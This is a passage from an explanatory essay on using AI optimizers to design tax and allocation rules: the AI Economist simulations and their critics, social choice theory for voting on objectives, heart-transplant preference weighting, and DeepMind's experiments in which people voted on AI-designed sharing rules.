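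The gap greatly affects the tax rate. With invented values of 0.3 for G and 1.5 for a, the formula gives a rate of 35 percent when the elasticity is 0.87 and 13 percent when it is 3. Zheng and colleagues consider interactions between workers a key reason for the gap.

The researchers used the best-performing elasticity in their comparisons, which made the Saez tax a strong baseline. No government could tune the formula this way, because it would have to rerun the whole economy for every value. In 2020, the researchers used an estimated elasticity, and their optimizer beat the Saez tax by 16 percent on equality times productivity. The weaker baseline may partly explain why that margin was larger than the later one, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

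### How workers shifted income between years

High earners learned to lower their taxes by alternating between years of high and low income. If the tax is 50 percent on the first 100 coins and 10 percent on anything above, someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. Earning 200 in one year and nothing in the next lowers the total to 60.

Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming. It is not evasion, since the workers cannot hide income. It did not occur under the US schedule, where rates rise with income, so a steady income is taxed least. The learned taxes lost more revenue as gaming increased but still raised the most overall. The optimizer had found a schedule that scored well despite the gaming, and its objective contained no term that treated gaming as unfair.

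### What the experiment shows about separating goals from means

The same training method scored best on both objectives, which is what separating value-setting from optimization requires of an optimizer. Nobody voted on the objectives in these experiments, but the results show when a vote would matter.

With four workers, the two objectives led to similar tax schedules, so choosing between them would have changed little. With ten, the schedules differed, and the equality-times-productivity objective produced lower rates overall. Voters could not have known this from reading the formulas. One remedy would be to run the optimizer on every candidate objective and publish the resulting schedules before the vote.

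The ranking of existing tax systems also depended on the objective. The Saez tax always scored higher than the US schedule on weighted welfare, but the US schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

Other results support letting an optimizer choose the means. On the divided maps, the best tax schedule for equality times productivity depended on who could reach the wood. The tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins was lower than the rates on income below 84 coins when the two most skilled workers could reach the wood, and higher when they couldn't. Few voters would have worked this out, and they would have no reason to vote on it because it is a question of fact.

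However, some value choices were in neither objective. The researchers decided that everyone would get an equal share of the revenue, so the optimizer could not direct money to the poorest workers or spend it on anything else. They also discounted future rewards by 0.2 percent per step, so a gain in welfare at the end of the tenth year, after 1,000 steps, counted for about 14 percent as much as the same gain at the start. They chose this rate for its practical benefits in training. In a real tax system, the rate would determine how much future welfare counts, and people who voted only on the formula for welfare might never hear of it.

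*A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (Dizaji, 2024) extends the AI Economist by letting six simulated workers vote on how to spend the tax revenue. In one version, they rank four raw materials, and the optimizer combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a material more points the higher a voter ranks it. The revenue is then used to increase the supply of the materials according to the combined ranking. The optimizer still sets the tax rates to maximize an objective that Dizaji chose. This reverses the proposed division of labour, since the voters choose a means and the designer sets the goal.

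### Tests with human participants

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played a five-minute version of the game under each of four systems, in random order: no tax, the US schedule, the Saez tax and a fixed schedule learned by the AI, which the researchers named "Camelback" after its shape. Participants received 5 dollars plus a bonus that depended on their utility. Their total pay averaged 11.26 dollars for about half an hour.

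The researchers changed the game to make it playable for people. They removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and they made building the only action that took effort. People earned less than the simulated workers, so the researchers also divided the tax bracket limits by three.

In the tests with people, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity, the objective it was trained for. Its lead on that measure was statistically significant over the economy without taxes, but not over the other two systems. On inverse-income-weighted welfare, it did significantly better than all three. The 16 percent lead in the simulations came from an optimizer that could change its rates every year, which the researchers did not test on people. The fixed schedule had been competitive with the Saez tax on both measures in simulation,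 so their similar scores on equality times productivity are unsurprising. The schedule did clearly better than the Saez tax only on a goal that the optimizer was not trained for. That is encouraging for the poorer participants, but the proposal requires the optimizer to do well on the goal people voted for.

The participants could not trade, which also limits the comparison. The 2022 results suggest that the optimizer beats the Saez formula partly because it accounts for how workers affect each other through trade.

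Some people also blocked others from reaching materials or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers did not do. The game's screen showed participants how many more houses they could profitably build. Real taxpayers rarely have such help, and it probably brought participants' behaviour closer to that of the simulated workers. The researchers also left out 14 of 125 games with very low total output, which often resulted from connection problems or inactive players.

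### Limits and criticisms

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation has few workers, simple utility functions and little basis in real data. It also assumes that people rationally pursue their own utility. They add that a complicated tax schedule may be hard to explain to the public, and that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and then hide behind the AI's results. They do not consider the taxes ready for real use. In a follow-up study, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), the researchers likewise call their work a proof of concept and do not endorse its policies for real policymaking.

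Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the AI Economist's workers all share one set of learned parameters. If one worker discovers a useful trick, the others acquire it too, so nobody can get ahead by learning faster. In a real economy, people who can afford good accountants learn to avoid taxes sooner than others do. An optimizer trained on workers who all learn the same tricks may therefore misjudge who will avoid its taxes.

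In the AI Economist simulation, the environment itself pays builders in coins for their houses. In the 2020 version, the researchers explained these coins as coming from a wider economy outside the simulation. Builders can therefore always sell a house at the same price, however many they build, and a tax can't reduce demand for houses.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive" because it depends on the choice of welfare function and on workers being limited to the simulation's list of actions, which excludes responses such as emigrating or hiding income. The survey also objects that nobody tested whether a different starting point for training would lead to a different outcome. Zheng and colleagues did find that repeated runs in the same setting produced similar taxes, but all the runs used the same sequence of training stages,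 so they might have missed other stable outcomes.

### Larger economies

Later researchers replaced the wood and stone with standard economic models. TaxAI, released in 2024, has households that work, save and consume, along with firms, a bank and a government. It uses US data and can simulate 10,000 households. Four workers in Gather-Trade-Build shifted income to avoid tax, which contradicts the survey's suggestion that only this larger scale could reveal tax avoidance.

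A follow-up to TaxAI reported output per person four times as high as under the Saez tax and nineteen times as high as under the 2022 US tax schedule, all in the same simulated economy. No plausible tax reform would multiply a country's output by nineteen, so a gain of that size is a reason to doubt the simulation before crediting the optimizer.

Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) generalized the AI Economist's design in *ADAGE*, a framework they describe as a Stackelberg game. The user chooses what the upper level maximizes, so it can design taxes or adjust a simulation to match real data. If the user enters negative welfare as the objective, the same program searches for the conditions that harm people most. The framework does not limit which objectives a user may enter.

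To test taxes, Evans and colleagues built an economy based on TaxAI. Their objective was the plain sum of household utilities, so every household counted equally. The government controlled the level and progressivity of income and wealth taxes. Under the learned taxes, households worked less, saved less and consumed more, and total welfare was higher than without taxes. Wealth inequality also fell, although the objective did not include it. The researchers compared the learned taxes only with an economy that had none, so the test does not show whether those taxes would outperform the Saez tax.

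### Combining learned policies with economic rules

In *EconGym*, Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that policies learned in a simulated world of wood and stone transfer poorly to real economies, and that most simulators model one policy at a time. Their platform covers more than 25 problems, including pensions, taxes and interest rates. It also lets several authorities act at once, each following a learned policy, a language model, a rule from economics or historical data.

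Some of their results for different combinations were:

| Tax authority | Pension authority | Central bank | Years the economy lasted | Output (billions) | Welfare (millions) | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Language model | Language model | 7 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 5 | 1.5 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
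| Saez tax | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 79 | 26.3 | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| Saez tax | Reinforcement learning | Language model | 78 | 30.6 | 1.17 | 0.32 |
| Historical data | None | Historical data | 73 | 23.3 | 1.26 | 0.36 |

The economies collapsed within a few years when AI controlled all three authorities without economic rules. They did far better when the Saez formula set the taxes and AI handled the rest. This suggests that the AI Economist's advantage over the Saez tax may not generalize. An optimizer that succeeds when it controls one policy in a small world may fail when several optimizers act on the same economy.

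Mi and colleagues conclude that the combinations of AI and economic rules achieve the highest output and welfare and the lowest inequality. Their figures support this for output and inequality, but the historical policies and a simple interest-rate rule on its own both scored higher on welfare, so the best policy again depends on the objective.

### More realistic workers

Newer software removes some of the early limits on size, though size alone doesn't make simulated people behave like real ones. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) presents a simulator that trains economies in seconds, where earlier versions took hours. It can handle hundreds of thousands of agents that learn independently, which would also answer the criticism about shared parameters.

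*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) therefore used survey data to train simulated households to imitate real ones, then adjusted the rest of the model until it matched the behaviour of the whole economy. The simulated distribution of household consumption overlapped with the real one by 94.9 percent, and forecasts of output and consumption for 2024 were within 0.8 percent of the actual figures. The model did worse on sudden changes such as the 2020 pandemic.

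The researchers also let a language model try out tax policies in this simulated economy before choosing one. Simulated output was 10.29 percent higher during an epidemic, and 8.89 percent higher without one, than when the language model chose directly. However, the model had particular trouble predicting changes in working hours, one of the main ways people respond to an income tax.

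## How votes are turned into an objective

In the AI Economist, researchers wrote the objectives. A community that wants to choose its own objective needs a procedure for combining many people's preferences into one formula. Social Environment Design (Zhang et al.) gives the fullest formal account of such a procedure but leaves the choice of voting rule open. That choice matters because the same preferences can produce different objectives under different rules.

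### Social Environment Design

Each voting round starts with a list of welfare functions, which Zhang and colleagues call W. The list might include the sum of everyone's utilities, the Nash measure, the utility of the worst-off person and functions written by the community. Each participant has a type, a hidden set of values that lets them rank at least some of the functions. Participants report their types, truthfully or not, and a voting rule f turns the reports into a single welfare function, w.

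The optimizer then solves this problem:

- Choose the rules φ that maximize w(φ, π), subject to D(φ₀, φ) ≤ δ.

Here π is the participants' behaviour, φ₀ is the set of rules the optimizer starts from, D measures the distance between two sets of rules, and δ is the largest distance the optimizer may move from φ₀. Another constraint carries the state over from the previous round.

The cap δ can delay the full effect of a vote by several rounds. Suppose the economy with three workers has no tax, voters choose the objective of helping the worst-off worker, and the rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points per round. The optimizer needs five rounds to reach the best rate of 44 percent. After two rounds, the worst-off worker has a utility of 1.07, compared with 1.31 at the end, so voters may reject the objective before seeing its full effect.

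Zhang and colleagues have the optimizer maximize the objective for the current round only, and leave longer horizons to future work. If a fishery's formula counted only the fish caught before the next vote, the optimizer would score highest by catching every fish. The formula therefore has to include a value for the fish that remain. The state carried into the next round can also include the participants' values, so one round's rules may affect how people vote in the next.

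The voting rule also takes the optimizer's own preferences as input. Zhang and colleagues include them so that the framework can express a moral principle or other bias that doesn't come from the voters. This also lets the framework cover auctions, where the seller may care only about revenue. But the definition doesn't limit how much these preferences count. A rule that ignored every ballot would satisfy it, so a community that wanted its votes to matter would have to write that requirement into f.

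### The apple-picking game

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the framework with a game in which seven simulated agents pick apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area the agents have picked clean. Every 50 steps, the optimizer taxes the harvest in three brackets (up to 10 apples, 11 to 20, and 21 or more) and shares the revenue equally. It sets new rates only at the end of each voting round, which covers several 50-step periods.

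Each agent has a selfishness σ between 0 and 1. Its reward is σ times its own apples after tax, plus 1 − σ times those of the agents it can see. The optimizer maximizes

η × (total harvest) + (1 − η) × (smallest individual harvest),

where the weight η is the average selfishness of the seven agents.

The game therefore has no ballots, and no agent can misreport its selfishness because the program reads it directly. Selfishness is also a poor substitute for a vote. All three workers in the earlier economy care only about their own utility, so this rule would set η to 1 and ignore the worst-off worker. But the lowest-paid worker does best under the objective that helps the worst-off.

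The total harvest and the poorest agent's harvest are also on different scales. Suppose one tax gives each of the seven agents 20 apples, 140 in total, and another produces 200 apples but leaves the poorest agent with 5. The optimizer chooses the equal harvest only if η, the agents' average selfishness, is below 0.2. Zhang and colleagues draw each agent's selfishness uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the average is that low only about once in 480 draws.

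They released code for the game but reported no experimental results, because they aimed to propose a research agenda. The game shows how to connect the parts of the framework but provides no evidence that any voting rule works.

### Ballots with three or more objectives

Suppose three anglers rank the walleye objectives as follows:

| Angler | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
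| 1 | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
| 2 | Steady catch | Trophy fish | Total catch |
| 3 | Trophy fish | Total catch | Steady catch |

Two of the three prefer total catch to a steady catch, two prefer a steady catch to trophy fish, and two prefer trophy fish to total catch. Whichever objective the optimizer receives, a majority would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

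The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a rule for combining rankings might be expected to meet:

- It works for every combination of rankings that people might submit.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one alternative to another, the combined ranking agrees.
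- No single voter's preferences always prevail.
- The combined order of any two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two.

With at least three alternatives and two voters, no rule meets all five.

Majority comparisons fail the second condition, and the Borda count fails the last, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose five anglers use a Borda count to choose between total catch and a steady catch. Three prefer total catch, so it wins by 3 points to 2. Someone then adds a second steady-catch formula, which raises each year's catch to the power 0.7 instead of 0.6, and all five anglers rank it just below the original. First place is now worth 2 points and second place 1. Total catch gets 6 points, but the original steady-catch formula gets 7 and wins, although no angler has changed how they rank the two.

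A community can still choose an objective, but it has to give up at least one condition. If it gives up independence, whoever writes the list of objectives can change which one wins by adding near-copies of objectives already on the list.

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so a community could avoid it by letting people give scores. Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. But an optimizer that maximizes total utility has to add them, and one that helps the worst-off person has to compare people's welfare. A community that puts these objectives on the ballot has already accepted such comparisons, so it has little reason to reject scores on Arrow's grounds.

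### Why voters may misreport

Scores don't stop people from voting strategically. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that strategic voting is possible under all significant voting systems that don't involve chance. Mark Satterthwaite published a related proof in 1975.

Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* gives the standard version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It covers rules that always pick a single winner from three or more alternatives, whatever preferences people hold. Every such rule has at least one of three faults: one fixed voter always gets their favourite, some alternative can never win, or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The first two are unacceptable in most elections, so any rule suitable for those elections must have the third.

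Suppose three anglers each vote for one objective and total catch wins any tie. One votes for total catch and another for a steady catch. The third likes trophy fish best and total catch least. An honest vote from the third angler would create a three-way tie, which total catch would win, so the third angler votes for a steady catch instead.

Conitzer and Walsh point out that strategic voting hides how popular the losing alternatives are, which makes it harder to find better ones for the next election. It also favours well-informed voters. Both problems matter here because the community votes repeatedly and some people will understand the optimizer much better than others.

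One possible defence is a voting rule that makes a successful misreport hard to find. For plurality voting and the Borda count, a simple procedure finds one whenever one exists, provided the voter knows the other ballots. Finding one is NP-hard for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes. But this protection requires a long list of alternatives, because with three objectives a voter can try all six possible rankings.

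### Averages and medians

A community could instead vote on the weight of a single goal, such as how much equality counts relative to output. Suppose five voters have ideal weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If they report honestly, the average is 0.5. The fourth voter can raise it to 0.58 by reporting 1. If the fifth voter also reports 1, the average reaches the fourth voter's ideal of 0.6.

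If all five voters exaggerate as much as it helps them, they report 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The average is back at 0.5, but the ballots no longer show that the fourth and fifth voters want different things. Averaging gives everyone a reason to exaggerate, and people who report honestly lose influence to those who exaggerate.

The median, or middle ballot, removes this incentive. It is 0.5 in this example and stays there if the fourth voter reports 1. That voter could change it only by reporting less than 0.5, which would move the result further from 0.6.

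The median is strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one ideal weight and, on either side of it, likes weights less the further away they are. With an odd number of voters, the median also beats every other weight in a majority vote. Conitzer and Walsh give tax rates as an example of alternatives that people can place in order along a line.

The median's drawback is that it does not reflect how far the other voters are from the middle. If three people want a weight of 0 and two want 1, the median is 0 and the average is 0.4. A community that wants to protect minorities may prefer the average, even though it gives voters a reason to exaggerate.

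Whether preferences are single-peaked also depends on the optimizer, because voters care about the weight only because of the rules it leads to. In the economy with three workers, the tax rises smoothly with the weight on the worst-off worker. A learned optimizer might choose very different rules at nearby weights, and then a voter could like 0.3 and 0.5 but dislike 0.4. The median would no longer be reliably strategy-proof.

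### Voting on the objective or on the tax

The example of the three workers shows that the ballot's wording can change the tax rate. Suppose each votes for whatever gives them the highest utility. If they choose between mean welfare and the welfare of the worst-off worker, mean welfare wins 2 to 1 and the optimizer sets no tax. If they vote directly on the tax rate, their ideal rates are 44 percent, 12.5 percent and 0, so the median is 12.5 percent.

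They could also vote on how much weight the objective gives to the worst-off worker, with the rest going to mean welfare:

| Question on the ballot | Result | Tax rate | Utility, wage 1 | Utility, wage 2 | Utility, wage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or worst-off welfare | Mean welfare | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| Tax rate, by median | 12.5 percent | 12.5 percent | 0.89 | 2.04 | 3.96 |
| Weight on the worst-off, by median | 0.18 | 12.5 percent | 0.89 | 2.04 | 3.96 |
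| Weight on the worst-off, by average | 0.39 | 24 percent | 1.13 | 2.01 | 3.47 |

Two of the three workers prefer the 12.5 percent tax to no tax, and two prefer it to the 44 percent tax. But the vote between two objectives can't produce the 12.5 percent tax, because neither objective leads to it.

A vote on the weight gets the same result as a vote on the tax if the middle worker knows that a weight of 0.18 leads to a 12.5 percent tax. In that case, the workers lose nothing by choosing goals instead of means. But the argument for separating goals from means was that voters shouldn't have to work out the means. Publishing the tax rate that follows from each weight would help, though people might then effectively be voting on the tax.

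The calculation also assumes that people vote out of self-interest. If the best-paid worker believed that the worst-off should come first, that objective would win 2 to 1 and the tax would be 44 percent.

### Several goals at once

Most communities have more than two goals, and taking the median weight for each goal can then fail. If three anglers each give all their weight to a different goal for walleye, the median weight for every goal is 0, so the optimizer has nothing to maximize.

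In less extreme cases, the community could rescale the medians so that they add up to 1, but this brings back the incentive to misreport. Suppose Ana wants to divide her weight equally between total catch and a steady catch:

| Angler | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Median, rescaled | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |

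If Ana reports 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the first two medians are both 0.4. Rescaling turns them into 0.5 and 0.5, which is exactly what she wanted.

In 2019, Rupert Freeman, David Pennock, Dominik Peters and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan developed a family of strategy-proof rules for dividing a budget. The rules add artificial ballots for each item and shift them together until the medians add up to the whole budget. Their strategy-proofness depends on voters judging a result by adding up how far each share is from their ideal. People voting on an optimizer's objective may not judge it this way, because they care about the resulting catch limits or taxes.

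*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies misreporting when people's preferences determine what an AI optimizes. In one example, there are two goals, and one person cares only about the first while another cares only about the second. Policy A scores 0.5 on both goals, and policy B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both people are honest, the optimizer adds up their weights and picks A, which scores 1 in total. If the first person pretends to dislike the second goal as much as they like the first, the second goal's weights cancel out and the optimizer picks B. The first person then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second person gets 0.

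Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one dishonest person can make the outcome of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of people. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategy-proof method must either follow one person or choose between two fixed options. Either approach can be terrible for the group. Ordinary cases may be much less severe.

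An alternative method takes the median weight for each goal and allows for uncertainty about what people want. People gain less from misreporting as each person answers more questions. With enough data on each person, the result also approaches the best possible one as more people take part.

However, the guarantee assumes that the optimizer can change its score on each goal without affecting the others. The vote matters least in that case, because the optimizer would push every goal with a positive weight as high as possible, whatever the size of the weight. People vote on weights because of conflicts that this assumption rules out. In a lake, for example, more trophy fish usually means a smaller catch.

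### Learning an objective from comparisons

Few people could say whether equality deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.4, so researchers often infer a formula from people's choices between pairs of outcomes. Developers of language models do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two responses, and developers train a reward model to give each response a score that predicts these choices. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which a response that scores one point higher than another has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred.

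When people disagree, this procedure is a voting rule, even if its designers think of it as measurement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the procedure behaves like a Borda count. With unlimited data and a separate score for each response, it ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. It therefore tends to favour compromises over responses that some people love and others hate.

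Like the Borda count, the procedure also handles near-copies poorly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the procedure violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the order of two responses depends on the other comparisons in the data. Near-copies are common because a language model can produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded areas, but someone still has to define similarity between responses.

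If the formula is a weighted sum of a few features, the learned scores can contradict a unanimous preference. The same weights have to fit every comparison, and many disputed comparisons can outweigh one that everyone agrees on.

Sometimes no set of weights can respect a preference that everyone shares. Suppose the formula is a weight times the size of the catch, and everyone prefers a medium catch to a small or large one. Any positive weight ranks the large catch first, and any negative weight the small one. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes adjusting each alternative's score separately, by the smallest amounts that let the result respect unanimous or majority preferences. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a 2024 remedy that adapts a voting rule instead of fitting scores in the usual way.

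Comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the Nash measure favours the first response. If each person makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population, and an optimizer could then maximize any welfare function.

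### Combining weights for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used comparisons to set an objective for allocating donor hearts. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the overall results of allocation systems, such as survival on the waiting list and years of life gained. An optimizer then searched for the allocation policy that best served the combined preferences.

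The researchers worked out each person's weights separately, which took about 40 comparisons, and then averaged them:

| Goal | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients receiving a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
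| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Shorter distances | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Biologically disadvantaged patients are harder to match because of their blood type or antibodies. The weights respondents gave to the goal of helping these patients have a standard deviation larger than their average, so a few respondents probably weighted it heavily while most gave it little weight. The median would probably have been lower than the average, and the choice between them could affect who gets a heart.

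The method of averaging also changes how much each respondent's views count, though few respondents would notice it. Suppose one person cares only about the first goal and another cares equally about all six. If each person's weights add up to 1, the first goal gets an average weight of 0.58. Zilberstein and colleagues, in their appendix, instead scale each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1. This reduces the first goal's share of the averaged weights to 0.41, because it gives more total weight to people who spread their support.

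In a simulation based on US data from 2019, the optimized policy achieved 95 percent of the score that perfect foresight would have allowed. The current US policy achieved 66 percent. Simply giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years achieved 92 percent, so most of the improvement didn't require detailed weights.

Each respondent answered ten further questions, and the learned weights correctly predicted about 76 percent of these answers. For the 13 people who had given written explanations, three language models that also received those explanations predicted no better than the weights did. A weighted sum therefore seems a reasonable summary of these preferences. Zilberstein and colleagues mention strategy-proof rules as a possibility but didn't test whether people would exaggerate. People would have more reason to do so if their answers affected the allocation of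 real hearts.

### Checking the final rules

A fair method of choosing the objective doesn't guarantee fair rules, because a powerful optimizer can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) therefore proposes testing the whole system as if it were a voting rule. One test is whether the outcome changes when two people swap ballots, and another is whether anyone would have done better by not voting. The system can fail the second test if it uses people's stated preferences to pursue an aim of its own.

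*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting rules to the optimizer's possible policies, without first combining people's preferences into one objective. For example, a community could look for the fishing rule that is in the top 30 percent of all possible rules for the most anglers. This avoids adding up utilities across people, and anglers don't have to agree on weights. The optimizer still needs information about what each angler values, and the community no longer has a single published formula to judge the optimizer against.

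## Experiments in which people voted on AI-designed rules

Most results so far come from simulations. In two Google DeepMind studies, thousands of paid players earned money under sharing rules, some designed by an AI, and then judged those rules. The AI's goal was to win votes in one study and to raise the group's total earnings in the other.

### The investment game

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used a four-player game. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins. The other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. Everyone decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common project. The project multiplies its coins by 1.6, and a sharing rule divides the proceeds.

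Three of the rival rules came from political philosophy. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, while the other three have 4 coins each and put in all of them. The project turns these 17 coins into 27.2, which the rules divide as follows:

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
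| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal sharing, a player who puts in a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, and contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for every coin put in, so people gave more over time, but the rich player stays far ahead. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat. The rich player had a reason to hold back, since if the other three put in everything, the rich player ends the round with 10 coins by giving nothing and 8.8 by giving everything.

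### An AI trained to win votes

A popular rule has to pay the poorer players well without driving the rich player out of the project. The AI looked for one by practising on simulated players, which Koster and colleagues trained on about 4,000 sets of data from people's earlier games.

The imitation players voted according to a formula based on a player's payout divided by the coins that player received each round, because this ratio best predicted votes in pilot games. If one rule pays 10 coins more than another over a whole game, a player who receives 10 coins a round has about an 80 percent chance of voting for it, and a player who receives 2 coins a round is almost certain to do so.

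During training, the AI competed against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among the simpler rules. Its inputs were what each player had received and contributed in the current round. The researchers gave it no memory of earlier rounds so that the resulting rule would be easier to describe.

The AI's rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, paying people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half.

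### How people voted

New groups of players first practised under equal sharing, then tried the AI's rule and a rival rule in random order before voting. Nobody explained the rules to them, and they knew the two rule-makers only as referees A and B.

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2 percent |
| Libertarian | 60.8 percent |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5 percent |
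| Rule trained on rational players | 57.2 percent |
| Trained human referees | 62.4 percent |

All five majorities are statistically significant. The figure for the human referees was 63.3 percent in the preprint and 62.4 percent in the published paper. The liberal egalitarian figure may be slightly high, because the preprint's breakdown by starting coins adds up to 1,768 votes, but the published total is 1,744. With a total of 1,768, the share is 53.8 percent.

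The rule trained on rational players came from an otherwise identical AI that practised on simulated players who maximized their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this AI paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who held most of the votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer players. When all four players started with 10 coins, the two AI rules were about equally popular, so training on simulated players that imitated real people mattered most when the starting amounts were unequal.

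To compare the AI with human referees, the researchers recruited 61 former players, trained them for up to an hour and paid them 2 pounds per vote. These referees were reluctant to give the rich player a low payout, and they did too little to reward poorer players who gave generously. The AI had practised for millions of simulated games, while the referees had practised for three and had a short refresher. The AI beat these briefly trained amateurs, but a specialist in taxation might have done better.

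The players voted mostly out of self-interest. In a questionnaire after the vote, the strongest predictor of a player's vote was which referee they thought would leave them personally better off. Players' views on fairness and on what was best for everyone also predicted their votes, but less strongly.

### The lottery vote

After the vote, each group played four more rounds for money. A lottery decided which rule applied, with each rule's chance equal to its share of the group's votes, so a rule with three of the four votes had a 75 percent chance. This is the same as drawing one ballot at random and following it.

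Each vote adds 25 percentage points to the chance that its rule is chosen, whatever the other players do. Voting for the rule you like less only lowers the chance of getting the one you prefer, so nobody gains by misreporting their preference. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply because the result depends on chance.

With only two options, a majority vote would also have been strategy-proof. But a player who expected the other three to agree would have had little reason to vote carefully, whereas every ballot counts in the lottery. The lottery would also remain strategy-proof with three or more rules to choose from, unlike plurality voting.

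A lottery works well for finding out what people prefer, but it would be an odd way to govern, because a rule with 54.5 percent of the vote would lose 45.5 percent of the time. Koster and colleagues report that the AI won the majority vote, but they are adding up ballots from many groups, none of which chose its rule by majority vote.

### Where the AI's rule did not win

The AI's small overall lead over the liberal egalitarian rule hides large differences between groups. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues list the vote by the number of coins the three poorer players received each round, along with the share that the imitation players had predicted:

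| Coins for each poorer player | Votes for the AI's rule | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.5 percent | 51.3 percent |
| 4 | 51.8 percent | 51.0 percent |
| 6 | 58.2 percent | 51.6 percent |
| 8 | 51.1 percent | 51.5 percent |
| 10 | 64.5 percent | 51.9 percent |

The published paper combines the two most unequal conditions and reports that the AI's rule got 47.4 percent of the votes, with no reliable difference between the rules (P = 0.897). However, the one-sided test checked only whether the AI's rule got more than half the votes, so it could not have shown that the AI's rule lost.

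In the most unequal condition, the AI's rule got 162 of 372 votes. If the votes were independent and the two rules equally popular, a result this far from half would occur less than 2 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker than that because the four members of each group voted after a shared experience, but the AI's rule may well have been less popular than its rival in this condition.

One reason may be that there was little to improve. A player with 2 coins can contribute only 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers' simulations suggested that the liberal egalitarian rule was already the best one there.

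The imitation players predicted almost the same narrow win in every condition, whereas real votes varied widely. They were good enough to train a popular rule but not to predict how popular it would be, so a community couldn't safely use them in place of an election.

### Learning what people vote for

The researchers chose both the voting formula and the training rival. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for both. Each group played two games under the same rule and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed only because people had played them differently.

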